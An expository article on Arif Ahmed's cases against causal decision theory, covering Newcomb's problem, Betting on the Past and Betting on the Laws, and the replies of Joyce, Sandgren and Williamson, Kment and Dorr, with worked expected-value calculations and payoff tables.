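# "Betting on the Past" and related cases against causal decision theory

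## Newcomb's problem and the search for clearer cases

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose, given what they believe and want. Most versions score each option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and recommend the option with the highest score. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the act, so it recommends the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had performed. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act you expect to have the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot causally affect.

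The difference between CDT and EDT rarely matters in ordinary life. Studying for an exam makes passing more likely, so it is also evidence that the student will pass. The theories disagree only when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to cause. In 2013 and 2014 the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed published several invented decision problems in which CDT seems to give plainly bad advice and EDT good advice. They are part of his larger argument, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), against the view that a rational agent needs to know about causes, which he thinks most philosophers hold. That debate began with Newcomb's problem, which is older and more famous than Ahmed's cases.

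### Two boxes and two formulas

Robert Nozick brought Newcomb's problem into philosophy in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. You know all of this, and you know that nothing you do today can affect what happened yesterday.

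| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose you are 99% confident that the predictor got it right, whichever act you perform. A degree of confidence of this kind is a credence, written Cr and running from 0 to 1. Gallow, in a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, sets the formulas of the two theories side by side. Both use a list of states of the world, S, that the act cannot influence, and here those are the two possible contents of the opaque box. EDT ranks an act A by

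V(A) = the sum over S of Cr(S | A) × value(A and S),

and CDT ranks it by

U(A) = the sum over S of Cr(S) × value(A and S).

The only difference is the "| A". EDT weights each state by your credence in it on the supposition that you have learnt you are doing A. CDT uses your credence in the state as it stands, before any such news. If we count a dollar as one unit of value, the evidential calculation, which Kment works through in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, goes like this:

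V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal calculation, let p be your credence that the million is in the box:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever p is. If you think there is a 50% chance that the million is there, U is 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. If you are 99% sure that it is there, U is 990,000 for one-boxing and 991,000 for two-boxing.

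CDT and EDT disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. By Lewis's condition in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), EDT favours one-boxing if your credence in the million given one-boxing exceeds your credence in it given two-boxing by more than 0.001. A predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers meets this condition. In Gallow's version of the puzzle, the predictor is right 60% of the time.

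### The case for taking both

The usual argument for two-boxing is that the opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing, and in either case you will have $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so you should take both. This argument does not use expected values.

Dominance arguments like the one for two-boxing can go badly wrong, and causalists have to explain why this one doesn't. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* gives the example of an extortionist in a car park who will smash your windscreen unless you pay $10. You should obviously pay, since paying protects the windscreen and a new one costs $1,000. But the same reasoning would favour refusing, because whether or not you come back to a broken windscreen, you will be $10 better off for not having paid. Causalists therefore restrict the principle to states of the world that the choice cannot influence. One act causally dominates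 another if it does better in every such state, and it is irrational to choose a causally dominated act. Paying the extortionist influences whether the windscreen is broken, so the restricted principle does not apply to that case. Your choice of boxes has no influence on yesterday's forecast, so two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing.

Evidentialists agree that the unrestricted dominance principle fails, but they propose a different restriction. As Weirich explains in a 2015 review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed allows dominance reasoning only where the acts are no evidence about the states. This restriction also handles the extortionist case, and it blocks the dominance argument for two-boxing. A causalist who appeals to dominance against Ahmed is therefore relying on a version of the principle that Ahmed rejects. Some two-boxers do not rely on that version either. Spencer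 and Wells think it is false in general, and defend two-boxing on the ground that you know two-boxing has the higher actual value, meaning the value of the outcome that would result if you chose it.

Kment sets out a related argument, which goes back to Nozick. If you could see inside the opaque box, you would take both boxes whether you saw a million or nothing. You therefore know, without looking, what a better-informed version of yourself would do, and it seems odd to do anything else merely because you know less.

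This argument has force because EDT also tells the better-informed self to take both boxes. Once you have seen the contents, your act is no longer evidence about them, so V and U are both $1,000 higher for two boxes than for one. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, by Wells, considers a predictor who is right 90% of the time. An evidentialist who does not look will take one box and expects $900,000, while one who looks will take both and expects $101,000. The evidentialist will therefore pay up to $799,000 to keep the box shut. Paying to avoid free and relevant information looks like a serious defect in a theory of rational choice. But Wells concedes that evidentialists who pay a small fee not to look still end up richer, on average, than causalists, and the argument for EDT starts from this fact.

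### The case for taking one

One-boxers nearly always get a million dollars and two-boxers a thousand, and everyone can foresee this before choosing. This argument for one-boxing is named after the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which is reported by Lewis, a two-boxer.

The taunt begs the question if it is a claim about expected returns. To say that one-boxing has the higher expected return is just to say that it has the higher V, and whether to maximize V is in dispute. Wells thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation. The inference is that EDT gave good advice to the people who followed it in Newcomb's problem, because that best explains why they reliably finish richer than people who follow CDT.

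Causalists also explain one-boxers' greater wealth by saying that the two groups had different opportunities. Wells illustrates this with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box according to eye colour, leaving a million for people judged to have blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both. The blue-eyed one-boxers get rich because of their eye colour, and their choice loses them $1,000 each time. Wells says the same about Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's scanner detects some feature of the brain instead of blue eyes. Lewis says more bluntly that the two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

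The eye-colour analogy is good, but it will not persuade a committed evidentialist. You know the colour of your own eyes, so taking one box in that case gives you no new evidence about the money, and EDT recommends taking both, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, your choice does give you new evidence about the money. To treat the cases alike, you must already think that such evidence is irrelevant to what you should do.

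Lewis saw that the causalist reply has this limit, and gave an argument for it. Suppose a predictor promises a million to anyone predicted to make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. If the promise is convincing, that choice has the higher V, so EDT now counts it as rational. Such a predictor is therefore impossible, and an evidentialist can never expect, at the time of choosing, that the irrational option will be the one that brings riches. The claim that a predictor can reward irrationality is a causalist doctrine, and one-boxers can consistently deny it. Lewis, with regret, called the result a standoff. A more recent paper, *Richness and rationality*, defends the same assessment.

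Causalists can also grant part of what makes one-boxing attractive. If you learn, before the predictor has studied you, that you will face the problem next year, CDT recommends turning yourself into a one-boxer, because doing so will cause the million to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a causalist who accepts this but still holds that one-boxing is a mistake once the boxes are on the table, so the dispute is only about that final choice.

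### What a better test would need

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which professional philosophers were still divided, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one. CDT's recommendation to take both boxes is therefore no objection to CDT for someone who already favors two-boxing.

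Making the predictor infallible doesn't help much either. Some one-boxers think this makes the problem a plain choice between a million dollars and a thousand, but causalists such as Howard Sobel reply that the million is already either there or not, and that taking both boxes still yields $1,000 more.

Ahmed thinks the richness argument is strong, but he wanted a case that would worry people it doesn't persuade. An early draft, *Causal Decision Theory is False* (2010), gives two reasons for looking beyond Newcomb's problem. The first is that people's intuitions about Newcomb's problem are split. When Ahmed tried a different case on people in philosophy seminars and in pubs, all of them, including causalists, picked the act that he thought CDT would reject. This informal poll is weak evidence, but its result is very different from the one Newcomb's problem gets. The second reason is that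 the story about the predictor is fantastic, so a causalist might not care if a theory gives bad advice to someone credulous enough to believe in such a being. This reason seems weaker. A decision theory ought to cover possible cases as well as likely ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives more realistic examples with the same structure, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two people who know that they think alike.

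A counterexample of the kind Ahmed was after has two premises:

- **Descriptive premise:** CDT recommends this act.
- **Normative premise:** this act is irrational, and the agent should do something else.

CDT is false if, in a single case, it recommends an act (the descriptive premise) and that act is foolish (the normative premise). *Causal Decision Theory is False* adds a background premise, that the agent is someone for whom CDT's advice should be correct. In Newcomb's problem, the descriptive premise is easy to establish but the normative one is not. It is hard to establish both because the easiest way to ensure that CDT recommends an act is to make the act causally dominate the alternatives, and that dominance is then an argument for the act. The intuition that the act is foolish has to be strong enough to survive this argument.

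### Determinism and what would have happened

Two of Ahmed's cases rely on determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including what people choose. More exactly, there is a true description of the world at some distant time, and a true statement of the laws, such that you do what you actually do in every possible world where both hold. Soft determinism is the view that a determined choice can still be free. For Ahmed's purposes, "free" need only mean that there is a point in deliberating, and so that a decision theory should yield advice.

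The other ingredient is the counterfactual, a conditional about what would happen if something were the case, such as "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000". On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and Lewis developed, a counterfactual is true if, among the possible worlds where its first part holds, its second part holds in those most like ours. Whether a counterfactual is true therefore depends heavily on which worlds count as most like ours. In Ahmed's example, Richard Nixon did not press the button on his washing machine. When we imagine what would have happened if he had, we naturally keep history the same until a moment or so before, then picture the button going down and the wash starting.

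If determinism is true, the actual past and the actual laws together guarantee that Nixon does not press the button, so a world in which he presses it must differ from ours in its past or its laws. Lewis keeps the past the same until just before the act and allows a small violation of the laws, which he called a miracle. For example, a neuron fires that did not actually fire, Nixon presses the button, and from then on everything obeys the laws again. Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman, prefer to keep the laws intact and let the whole past be slightly different.

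Lewis's convention helps causalists get the answer they want in Newcomb's problem. In its best-known form, due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, CDT weights each outcome by your credence that it would result if you performed the act. If you hold the past fixed, yesterday's forecast stays the same whichever choice you imagine making, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. If you let the past vary with the choice, and reason that the predictor would have foreseen your taking one box, the same formula can favour one-boxing. Ahmed doubts that a theory that allows this reasoning deserves to be called causal. But the convention also commits causalists to taking seriously, as things that would happen if they chose otherwise, sequences of events that break the actual laws. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, observes that it is easy to turn this feature of the standard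 account into counterexamples to CDT.

Ahmed published two such cases in 2013. Betting on the Past appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, in a paper called "Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past". Betting on the Laws appeared in the *Philosophical Review*, in a paper called "Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample". The other two cases, Dicing with Death and Newcomb Insurance, require a good predictor but not determinism. Dicing with Death comes from a 2014 paper of the same name, and Newcomb Insurance from the 2014 book.

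## Betting on the Past and whether the agent has a real choice

In Betting on the Past, which involves no predictor, someone has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it and offers you two bets, one of which you must take. Before you choose, you learn that P is the claim that the world was once in a state that would cause you to take Bet 2 now. You are confident that soft determinism is true, so you believe your choice is both determined and free.

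| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is about the past, which you cannot affect, so CDT uses the same credence in P to assess both bets. If we call that credence c, then

U(Bet 1) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

U(Bet 2) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead of Bet 2 whatever c is. But if you take Bet 1, the past did not cause you to take Bet 2, so P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2 and determinism is true, the past did cause you to take it, so P is true and you win $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1 for someone certain of determinism. Ahmed's paper *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* concludes that CDT ranks a bet you are certain to lose above one you are certain to win, and that this refutes CDT. Kment agrees about the case, and compares Bet 1 to a bet that you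 are not taking that very bet.

The lopsided payoffs in Ahmed's case are important because CDT's advice is easier to defend without them. In McNamara's simpler offer, if you accept, you win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept, and lose $1 if they don't. Accepting looks like a sure way to win $1. CDT values accepting at 2c − 1, where c is your credence that you are determined to accept, and declining at 0. It therefore advises you to accept if you expect to accept, and to decline if you expect to decline. That is odd advice, but a causalist could hope that you start out with the right expectation. This hope doesn't help in Ahmed's case, because Bet 1 causally dominates Bet 2 and CDT has to recommend Bet 1 whatever you expect to do.

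### What P has to say

The loose version of P gives causalists a reply. Whether the past caused you to take Bet 2 depends partly on whether you take Bet 2, which you can influence. If taking Bet 2 helps to make P true, CDT can recommend it, and the case is not a counterexample.

Ahmed's paper goes through the betting mechanism, soft determinism and the content of P one at a time. Later statements of the case include tight versions such as Kment's, which turns the bets into bodily movements. Raising your arm counts as taking Bet 1 and not raising it counts as taking Bet 2, so a complete physical description of the world settles which bet you have taken.

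Let H describe the universe at some past time and let L state the laws, where H and L together entail that you take Bet 2. P is the proposition that H and L both hold in the actual world. You also know that if P is false, you take Bet 1. Because P is about the actual world, its truth doesn't depend on your choice. If you had chosen differently, H or L would have been false, but it would still be true that both hold in our world. This independence holds on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which allows a small miracle, and also on the rival account, which keeps the laws and lets the past vary. Kment reaches the same result with two separate bets, one for each account.

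The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* diagnoses the underlying problem well. CDT tells you to hold fixed whatever you cannot causally affect, which includes both the past and the laws. But together these entail what you will do, so you cannot hold both fixed and still compare two different acts. The causalist has to stop holding one of them fixed, and the case creates a problem for CDT whichever one that is.

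It also distinguishes causal independence from nomological independence, meaning independence under the laws of nature. P is causally but not nomologically independent of your choice. Given determinism, the laws guarantee that P is false if you take Bet 1 and true if you take Bet 2. The laws therefore allow only two cells of the table, the ones where you lose $1 and win $1. The argument that Bet 1 is $9 better relies on comparing each of these with a cell that the laws exclude.

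Ahmed allows dominance reasoning only when the acts are no evidence about the states, and here they are about as strong evidence as they could be. A weaker condition, that the states be nomologically independent of the acts, would also block the argument for Bet 1. Causalists should find this condition easier to accept, because it still allows the dominance argument for two-boxing as long as the laws allow the predictor to make mistakes.

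### The parallel with Newcomb's problem

One of the six objections Ahmed's paper answers appeals to the agency theory of causation. As Gallow explains it, this theory counts C as a cause of E when it would be rational to bring about C if E were all you wanted. If all you wanted was for P to be true, taking Bet 2 would seem rational, so an agency theorist could say that taking Bet 2 causes P. CDT would then give the right answer, but it would have to let present choices cause past facts. A causalist who allows that will find it hard to maintain that you can't influence the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

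A more serious objection is that the case is just Newcomb's problem again. A causalist who takes Bet 1 and loses $1 can say that P was false, so Bet 2 would have cost $10. Two-boxers who get only $1,000 defend their choice in a similar way. Weirich, in his review of Ahmed's book, likens the case to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never errs, where causalists still take both boxes. Adam Elga, whom McNamara quotes, thinks the conditions of the dominance argument hold in Betting on the Past just as much as in a standard Newcomb problem, and that people who like the spirit of CDT are under some pressure to take Bet 1. Fusco (2023), who defends CDT against a challenge from Elga, also treats the laws as a kind of predictor.

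The parallel is real, but a committed two-boxer can use it to defend Bet 1, and someone who finds Bet 1 absurd can use it to attack two-boxing. It is also weaker for the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem than for the version with an infallible predictor. If the predictor is right about 99% of two-boxers, one two-boxer in a hundred wins $1,001,000, whereas nobody could win the $10 in Betting on the Past without a breach of the laws of nature.

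Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, press this point against "die-hard" causalists who would take Bet 1. They ask why, if you are not free to break the laws, you should do something that can only turn out well if the laws are different. A die-hard can answer that they take Bet 1 because Bet 2 would have been worse, not because they hope to win $10. That answer is consistent, but the agent is certain that the worse outcome cannot lawfully happen. The two sides disagree about whether such an outcome can be a reason for anything.

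### Joyce's reply: there is nothing to decide

Another objection on Ahmed's list is that we should drop soft determinism. If the past and the laws already settle which bet you take, you have no decision to make, so CDT cannot have given you bad advice. Sobel argued in 1988 that a consistent agent facing an infallible predictor cannot think that both acts are open. Sandgren and Williamson reply that this reasoning would leave determinists with no decisions at all, because they believe that the past and the laws allow only one act on every occasion, including when they wonder whether to carry an umbrella.

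The causal decision theorist James Joyce gave a more careful version in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. For Joyce, whether you face a choice depends on how the decision is framed. When you decide whether to take an umbrella, the states that matter are rain and no rain, and you can take it or leave it in either state. You could add a description of what the laws make you do, but this is only necessary in a case like Betting on the Past, where the payoffs depend on P and P settles your act. Sandgren and Williamson quote Joyce as saying that someone who deliberates over states like these is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". They are finding out what they will do, and since they could not have done otherwise, they could not have done better. McNamara reports that Joyce has stressed in conversation that this is a special feature of certain decision problems, and that someone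 certain of determinism can still see themselves as free in general.

Joyce's view also yields advice for an agent who isn't certain of determinism. Kment's example is an agent who is highly confident that a deterministic principle L is a law, and who bets on a proposition P about yesterday. If L holds, only one of the two bets is compatible with the past and the laws, so on Joyce's view the agent has no choice to make. Both bets are open if L fails, so the agent should deliberate only on that supposition. If their credence in P on that supposition is q, Bet 1 is worth 11q − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11q − 10, so they should take Bet 1. Bet 1 is also no longer self-defeating, because without L, taking it doesn't guarantee that P is false.

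This reply is strong and resembles some sensible reasoning. A voter deciding between two candidates might consider only the possibility that their vote is decisive, because otherwise the result is the same however they vote. But if L holds in Betting on the Past, people who take Bet 2 win $1 and people who take Bet 1 lose $1. Joyce has to say that this difference gives an agent no reason to take Bet 2, because no agent in those circumstances could have moved from one group to the other.

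Kment doubts that there is no real decision when the past and the laws determine the act. They might determine it by determining that you make a genuine decision to perform it. It is also unclear what Joyce's advice would be for someone who is certain of determinism and has no other possibility to fall back on. Kment then tests the reply with a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
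| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on determinism | win $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet on indeterminism | lose $1,000,000 | win $1 |

Suppose you are 99% confident of determinism, whichever bet you take. Betting on it has an expected value of $990,000, and betting against it about −$990,000. If you should deliberate only on the supposition that your act is undetermined, you should consider only the payoffs if determinism is false, where betting against it gets you an extra dollar. You would then accept a 99% chance of losing a million dollars for the sake of that dollar, which seems crazy.

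Joyce may have a reply to this example. The statement that determinism is true doesn't by itself entail which bet you take. The states in this table therefore don't settle your act, and on the 2016 view about framing, the bet could count as a genuine choice. Kment's bet refutes the simple rule that you should set aside every possibility in which the laws fix what you do, but it doesn't clearly refute the rule that you lack a choice when the states needed to specify the payoffs also entail your act.

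The narrower rule also has problems. Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about a deterministic hypothesis should affect whether you have a choice. If you can't excuse an ordinary decision by saying that the universe made it for you, it is hard to see why you could once money depends on what the universe determined.

They also describe a bet in which the agent seems to need advice. Act 1 pays $0, −$100 or $200 in states P, Q and R, and act 2 pays $100, $0 or $0. P determines that the agent does act 2, and Q and R each determine that the agent does act 1. Barbara is practically certain of Q, so act 1 would almost certainly lose her $100. Ian is practically certain of R, so act 1 would almost certainly win him $200. It seems obvious that Barbara should do act 2 and Ian should do act 1, but on Joyce's view neither of them faces a decision.

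Their last example is the most difficult for Joyce, because each state rules out one act and leaves two:

| | P (rules out act 1) | Q (rules out act 2) | R (rules out act 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Act 2 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Act 3 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

In this case you have a real choice whichever state is actual, so CDT has to recommend an act. If you give the states equal credence, the expected value of act 1 under CDT is about $33, and that of each other act is about $7. But the $100 is available only in the state that rules out act 1, so act 1 will get you nothing. Joyce's own refinement of CDT, on which you keep revising your credences as you notice yourself leaning towards an act, does not avoid the problem. Sandgren and Williamson calculate that deliberation settles where you are 17/19 likely to do act 1.

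In a 2018 chapter, Joyce defends CDT against other counterexamples, some involving predictors and coin flips. The chapter's definition of a Newcomb problem, as Gallow reports it, is also relevant to Betting on the Past. Joyce requires you to be certain that you will perform an act if and only if your brain was in the matching state beforehand, and the prediction to be correlated with that brain state. A Newcomb problem therefore already contains a past state that settles what you do. It seems to be a real choice by Joyce's 2016 standard because the money depends on the prediction, which can be wrong about your brain, and not on the brain state itself.

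### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson accept that the agent has a choice and that Bet 2 is correct, but they want to remain causalists. Their example is Simone, who is certain of determinism and has a credence of 0.99 in a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that H and the laws determine that she will not bet. CDT values betting at $9,899.90, but she can bet only if H is false, so she would lose $10 by betting.

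Their proposal, selective causal decision theory, has three steps. First, for each act, you exclude the states in which you are certain that performing that act would break the laws. Second, you rescale your credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1. Third, you calculate expected utility in the usual causal way. In Betting on the Past, you could lawfully take Bet 1 only if P is false, in which case you lose $1, and Bet 2 only if P is true, in which case you win $1. Using Ahmed's payoffs, Kment therefore calculates that Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, no combination of act and state breaks the laws, so you exclude nothing and two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

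EDT assigns these same values, which raises the suspicion that the repair is really EDT. Ahmed argues that any theory worth calling causal has to give weight to what would happen if you acted otherwise, even when you are certain that the worlds in question are not actual. Sandgren and Williamson reply that they exclude an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because the act is evidence against it. On their view, counterfactuals belong in the calculation of expected utility, but a causalist may use other beliefs to decide what goes into it. This distinction seems fair, but their view requires giving up the principle most people use to argue for two-boxing, that one should never choose a causally dominated act.

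The repair also depends on how sure you must be that an outcome would break the laws before you exclude it. Sandgren and Williamson consider excluding only what you are certain is unlawful, whatever you are sufficiently confident is unlawful, or whatever you know is unlawful, and they do not choose among the three. Suppose you are 99% confident that P determines Bet 2 and that its falsity determines Bet 1. If you exclude only what you are certain is unlawful, you should take Bet 1 after all. That standard looks unsatisfying as an answer to Ahmed, whose agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain of it.

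Kment's objection applies even if you are certain. Someone tossed a coin yesterday while you were away, and it was biased towards tails, so your credence in heads is 0.4. P says that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws necessitate that you do not raise your arm. Raising your arm is a bet that either P is true or the coin landed heads. Not raising it is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. A winning bet pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing. You are certain of determinism, and the coin is independent of what you do. CDT gives

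U(raise) = c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.6c + 0.4

U(don't raise) = 0.6c

and so recommends raising your arm. But if you raise it, P is false, and you can only win through heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If you don't raise it, P is true, and you win if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. You should keep your arm down.

Kment argues that the repair doesn't help, because you could lawfully win or lose with either act. The rule therefore has no outcome to exclude, and the calculation is the same as CDT's. Kment's version of the rule excludes whole outcomes, such as winning by raising your arm. Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes somewhat more, because it excludes combinations of an act with a hypothesis about what each act would bring about. It still gives the wrong answer. If c is 0.5, raising your arm is worth about $0.57 and keeping it down about $0.43. To get the intuitive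 values of $0.40 and $0.60, the states would have to specify separately whether P is true and how the coin landed. Sandgren and Williamson could try to amend the theory in this way, but they define their states more coarsely, by what each act would bring about.

Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that the repair does well at avoiding Ahmed's counterexamples and at letting agents deliberate about predetermined choices, but doubts that it can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. For example, it seems to recommend one-boxing if you are certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then break the laws, and so would taking one box and finding nothing. With those outcomes excluded, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

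In a 2015 paper, Ahmed tried to extend this result to every Newcomb problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time can be described as a 99% chance of a predictor who is certainly right and a 1% chance of one who is certainly wrong. If you exclude the impossible outcomes in each case and then take the weighted average, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values as in EDT. Sandgren and Williamson reject this description because "the predictor is certainly right" does not specify what each act would bring about, so it cannot serve as a state in their theory. Their reply defends two-boxing when the predictor is an ordinary fallible one, but not when you are certain that the laws guarantee the predictor's success.

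## Betting on the Laws and whether two-boxing survives it

Alice is a scientist who is nearly certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She has to affirm or deny L, and she cares only about saying something true.

| | L is true | L is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirm L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

Alice should obviously affirm L. In "Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample" (2013), Ahmed argued that CDT permits her to deny it. Causalists find Betting on the Laws harder to dismiss than Betting on the Past, where a committed two-boxer can accept the losing bet as another Newcomb problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *Decision-making under determinism*, leans towards that reaction to Betting on the Past. But in a later post, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he shares Ahmed's intuition about the laws and calls Betting on the Laws the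 real challenge to CDT.

### Why CDT favours denying the law

In the best-known form of CDT, the value of affirming L is Alice's credence that she would speak truly if she affirmed it, and the value of denying L is her credence that she would speak truly if she denied it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, set out Ahmed's argument premise by premise. The main step is that if Alice would speak truly by affirming L, she would also speak truly by denying it. To see why, suppose she would speak truly by affirming L.

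- If she does in fact affirm L, then L is true, and L and the past together entail that she affirms it. Now imagine that she denies L instead. On Lewis's account the past stays the same, and L with that past would make her affirm L. So L must be false in the imagined situation, and her denial would be true.
- If she in fact denies L, then L is true in the imagined situation where she affirms it. That situation has the same past as ours, so L and our past entail that she affirms L. But she doesn't affirm it. So L is actually false, and her denial is true.

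Her credence that she would speak truly by denying L therefore can't be lower than her credence that she would speak truly by affirming it. CDT ranks denying L at least as high as affirming it, no matter how strong her evidence for L is. The scores she would get in each situation show where the result comes from:

| | If Alice affirmed L | If Alice denied L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L is true and she affirms it | 1 | 1 |
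| L is true and she denies it | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

If Alice is certain of L, the two acts tie, so Ahmed's argument shows only that denying L is weakly preferred. If she is 99% sure of L, denying it is better by 0.01 because of the bottom row, assuming that L, if false, would still be false whichever act she chose.

A small incentive makes the preference strict even for an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic and never violated. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an example with two bets. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. If the agent takes A, they win $10, but B would have paid $11 because taking it would have required a miracle. If the agent takes B, they win $1, but A would have paid nothing because taking it would have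 required a miracle. B is $1 better in both cases, so CDT recommends it, even though the agent is certain that there are no miracles.

*Decision-making under determinism* considers how someone who denied L on these grounds could explain her denial to a colleague. She would have to say that she believes L, but that L would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she was bound to say something false. It is hard to imagine the colleague being satisfied.

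### The causal betting principle

Ahmed supports the normative premise, that Alice should affirm L, with a general principle about bets. Suppose you must choose between a bet on Q and a bet on R that have the same payoffs for winning and for losing, and you are certain that your choice does not affect whether Q or R is true. If you are more confident of Q than of R, the only rational choice is to bet on Q. Affirming L is in effect a bet on L, and denying it is a bet against L at the same stakes, so Alice should affirm it.

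Kment refutes this principle with a variant of Betting on the Past. P is again the claim that the past and the actual laws make you keep your arm down, and you think P is more likely than not. You can bet on P by raising your arm or against P by keeping it down, at equal stakes. By Ahmed's principle, you should raise your arm. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose.

Kment's variant doesn't help CDT much. In it, you know that betting on P guarantees that P is false. Alice knows nothing like that about L, and learning that she was about to affirm L would give her no reason to doubt it. The intuition that she should affirm L is also more secure than any principle Ahmed could derive it from.

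### Keeping the laws and changing the past

CDT can easily get Alice's case right if the states are simply "L is true" and "L is false". Affirming L is then worth her credence in L, and denying it is worth her credence that L is false. Williamson and Sandgren think these are the right states, since everyone agrees that Alice has no influence over the laws. The obstacle is Lewis's account of counterfactuals, on which L would have been false if she had done otherwise. Several causalists therefore blame that account rather than CDT.

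In "Against Counterfactual Miracles" (2016), Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ. If Alice had denied L, L would still have been true, and the universe would have been slightly different in its microscopic details all the way back. Affirming L is then worth her credence in L. This account also handles Kment's version of Betting on the Past, where P concerns whatever state the universe was in yesterday. If you had taken Bet 1, that state would have been different and P would have been false.

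Kment responds with a bet that fixes the past and lets the laws vary. You bet on the proposition that the *actual* state of the universe yesterday, combined with whatever the laws are, necessitates that you keep your arm down. The payoffs are the same as in Betting on the Past, with raising your arm as Bet 1. On Dorr's account, the laws would be the same whatever you did, so the truth of this proposition doesn't depend on your choice. CDT therefore values raising your arm at $9 more than keeping it down. But if you raise it, the proposition is false and you lose $1.

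Williamson and Sandgren have a simpler example. A scientist who is convinced of determinism, and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, has to affirm or deny that it was. The argument about Alice now works with the past in place of the laws, so Dorr's version of CDT permits the scientist to deny something that the evidence overwhelmingly supports. Dorr thinks that cases like this are too outlandish for our intuitions about them to count for much, but causalists have usually been willing to take Newcomb's problem seriously, and it is unrealistic too. Dorr also points out that people devote their lives to discovering the laws, while hardly anyone tries to learn the exact microscopic state of the universe at some past time. That is a fair point about how we talk, but it doesn't improve the advice.

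Schwarz raises a different worry in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. Suppose that if you had lowered your hand, the past would have been one you prefer. Lowering your hand still wouldn't be the reason the past was that way, so it is unclear why this should count in favour of lowering it. Even so, Schwarz prefers Dorr's version of CDT to EDT.

### Keeping both

Williamson and Sandgren want both the past and the laws to stay the same when we imagine Alice choosing differently. No possible world is like that if determinism is true, so one of their proposals follows Daniel Nolan in using impossible worlds. In the nearest world where Alice denies L, the past is the same, L is still true, and together they still entail that she affirms L. Affirming L would then be right exactly when L is true.

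The drawback is that counterfactuals now describe contradictory situations. Williamson and Sandgren need a rule that minimizes the contradictions, because otherwise the nearest world where Alice denies L might be one where she also affirms it, and CDT would again permit denying it. *Decision-making under determinism* explores a similar proposal, but Schwarz worries there about how to assign values to inconsistent outcomes.

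Williamson and Sandgren's other proposal uses only possible worlds. When Alice affirms L, she is plausibly claiming that L holds in the actual world, and that claim would still be true if she had acted differently, even if L would then have been false. CDT then recommends affirming L. A critic can stipulate that the bet is on L itself, not on whether L holds in the actual world. They answer that this version isn't a genuine decision, because how Alice's acts affect the outcome would depend on which act she chose. They then have to explain away the strong impression that she should still affirm L, and they say that we confuse the two bets.

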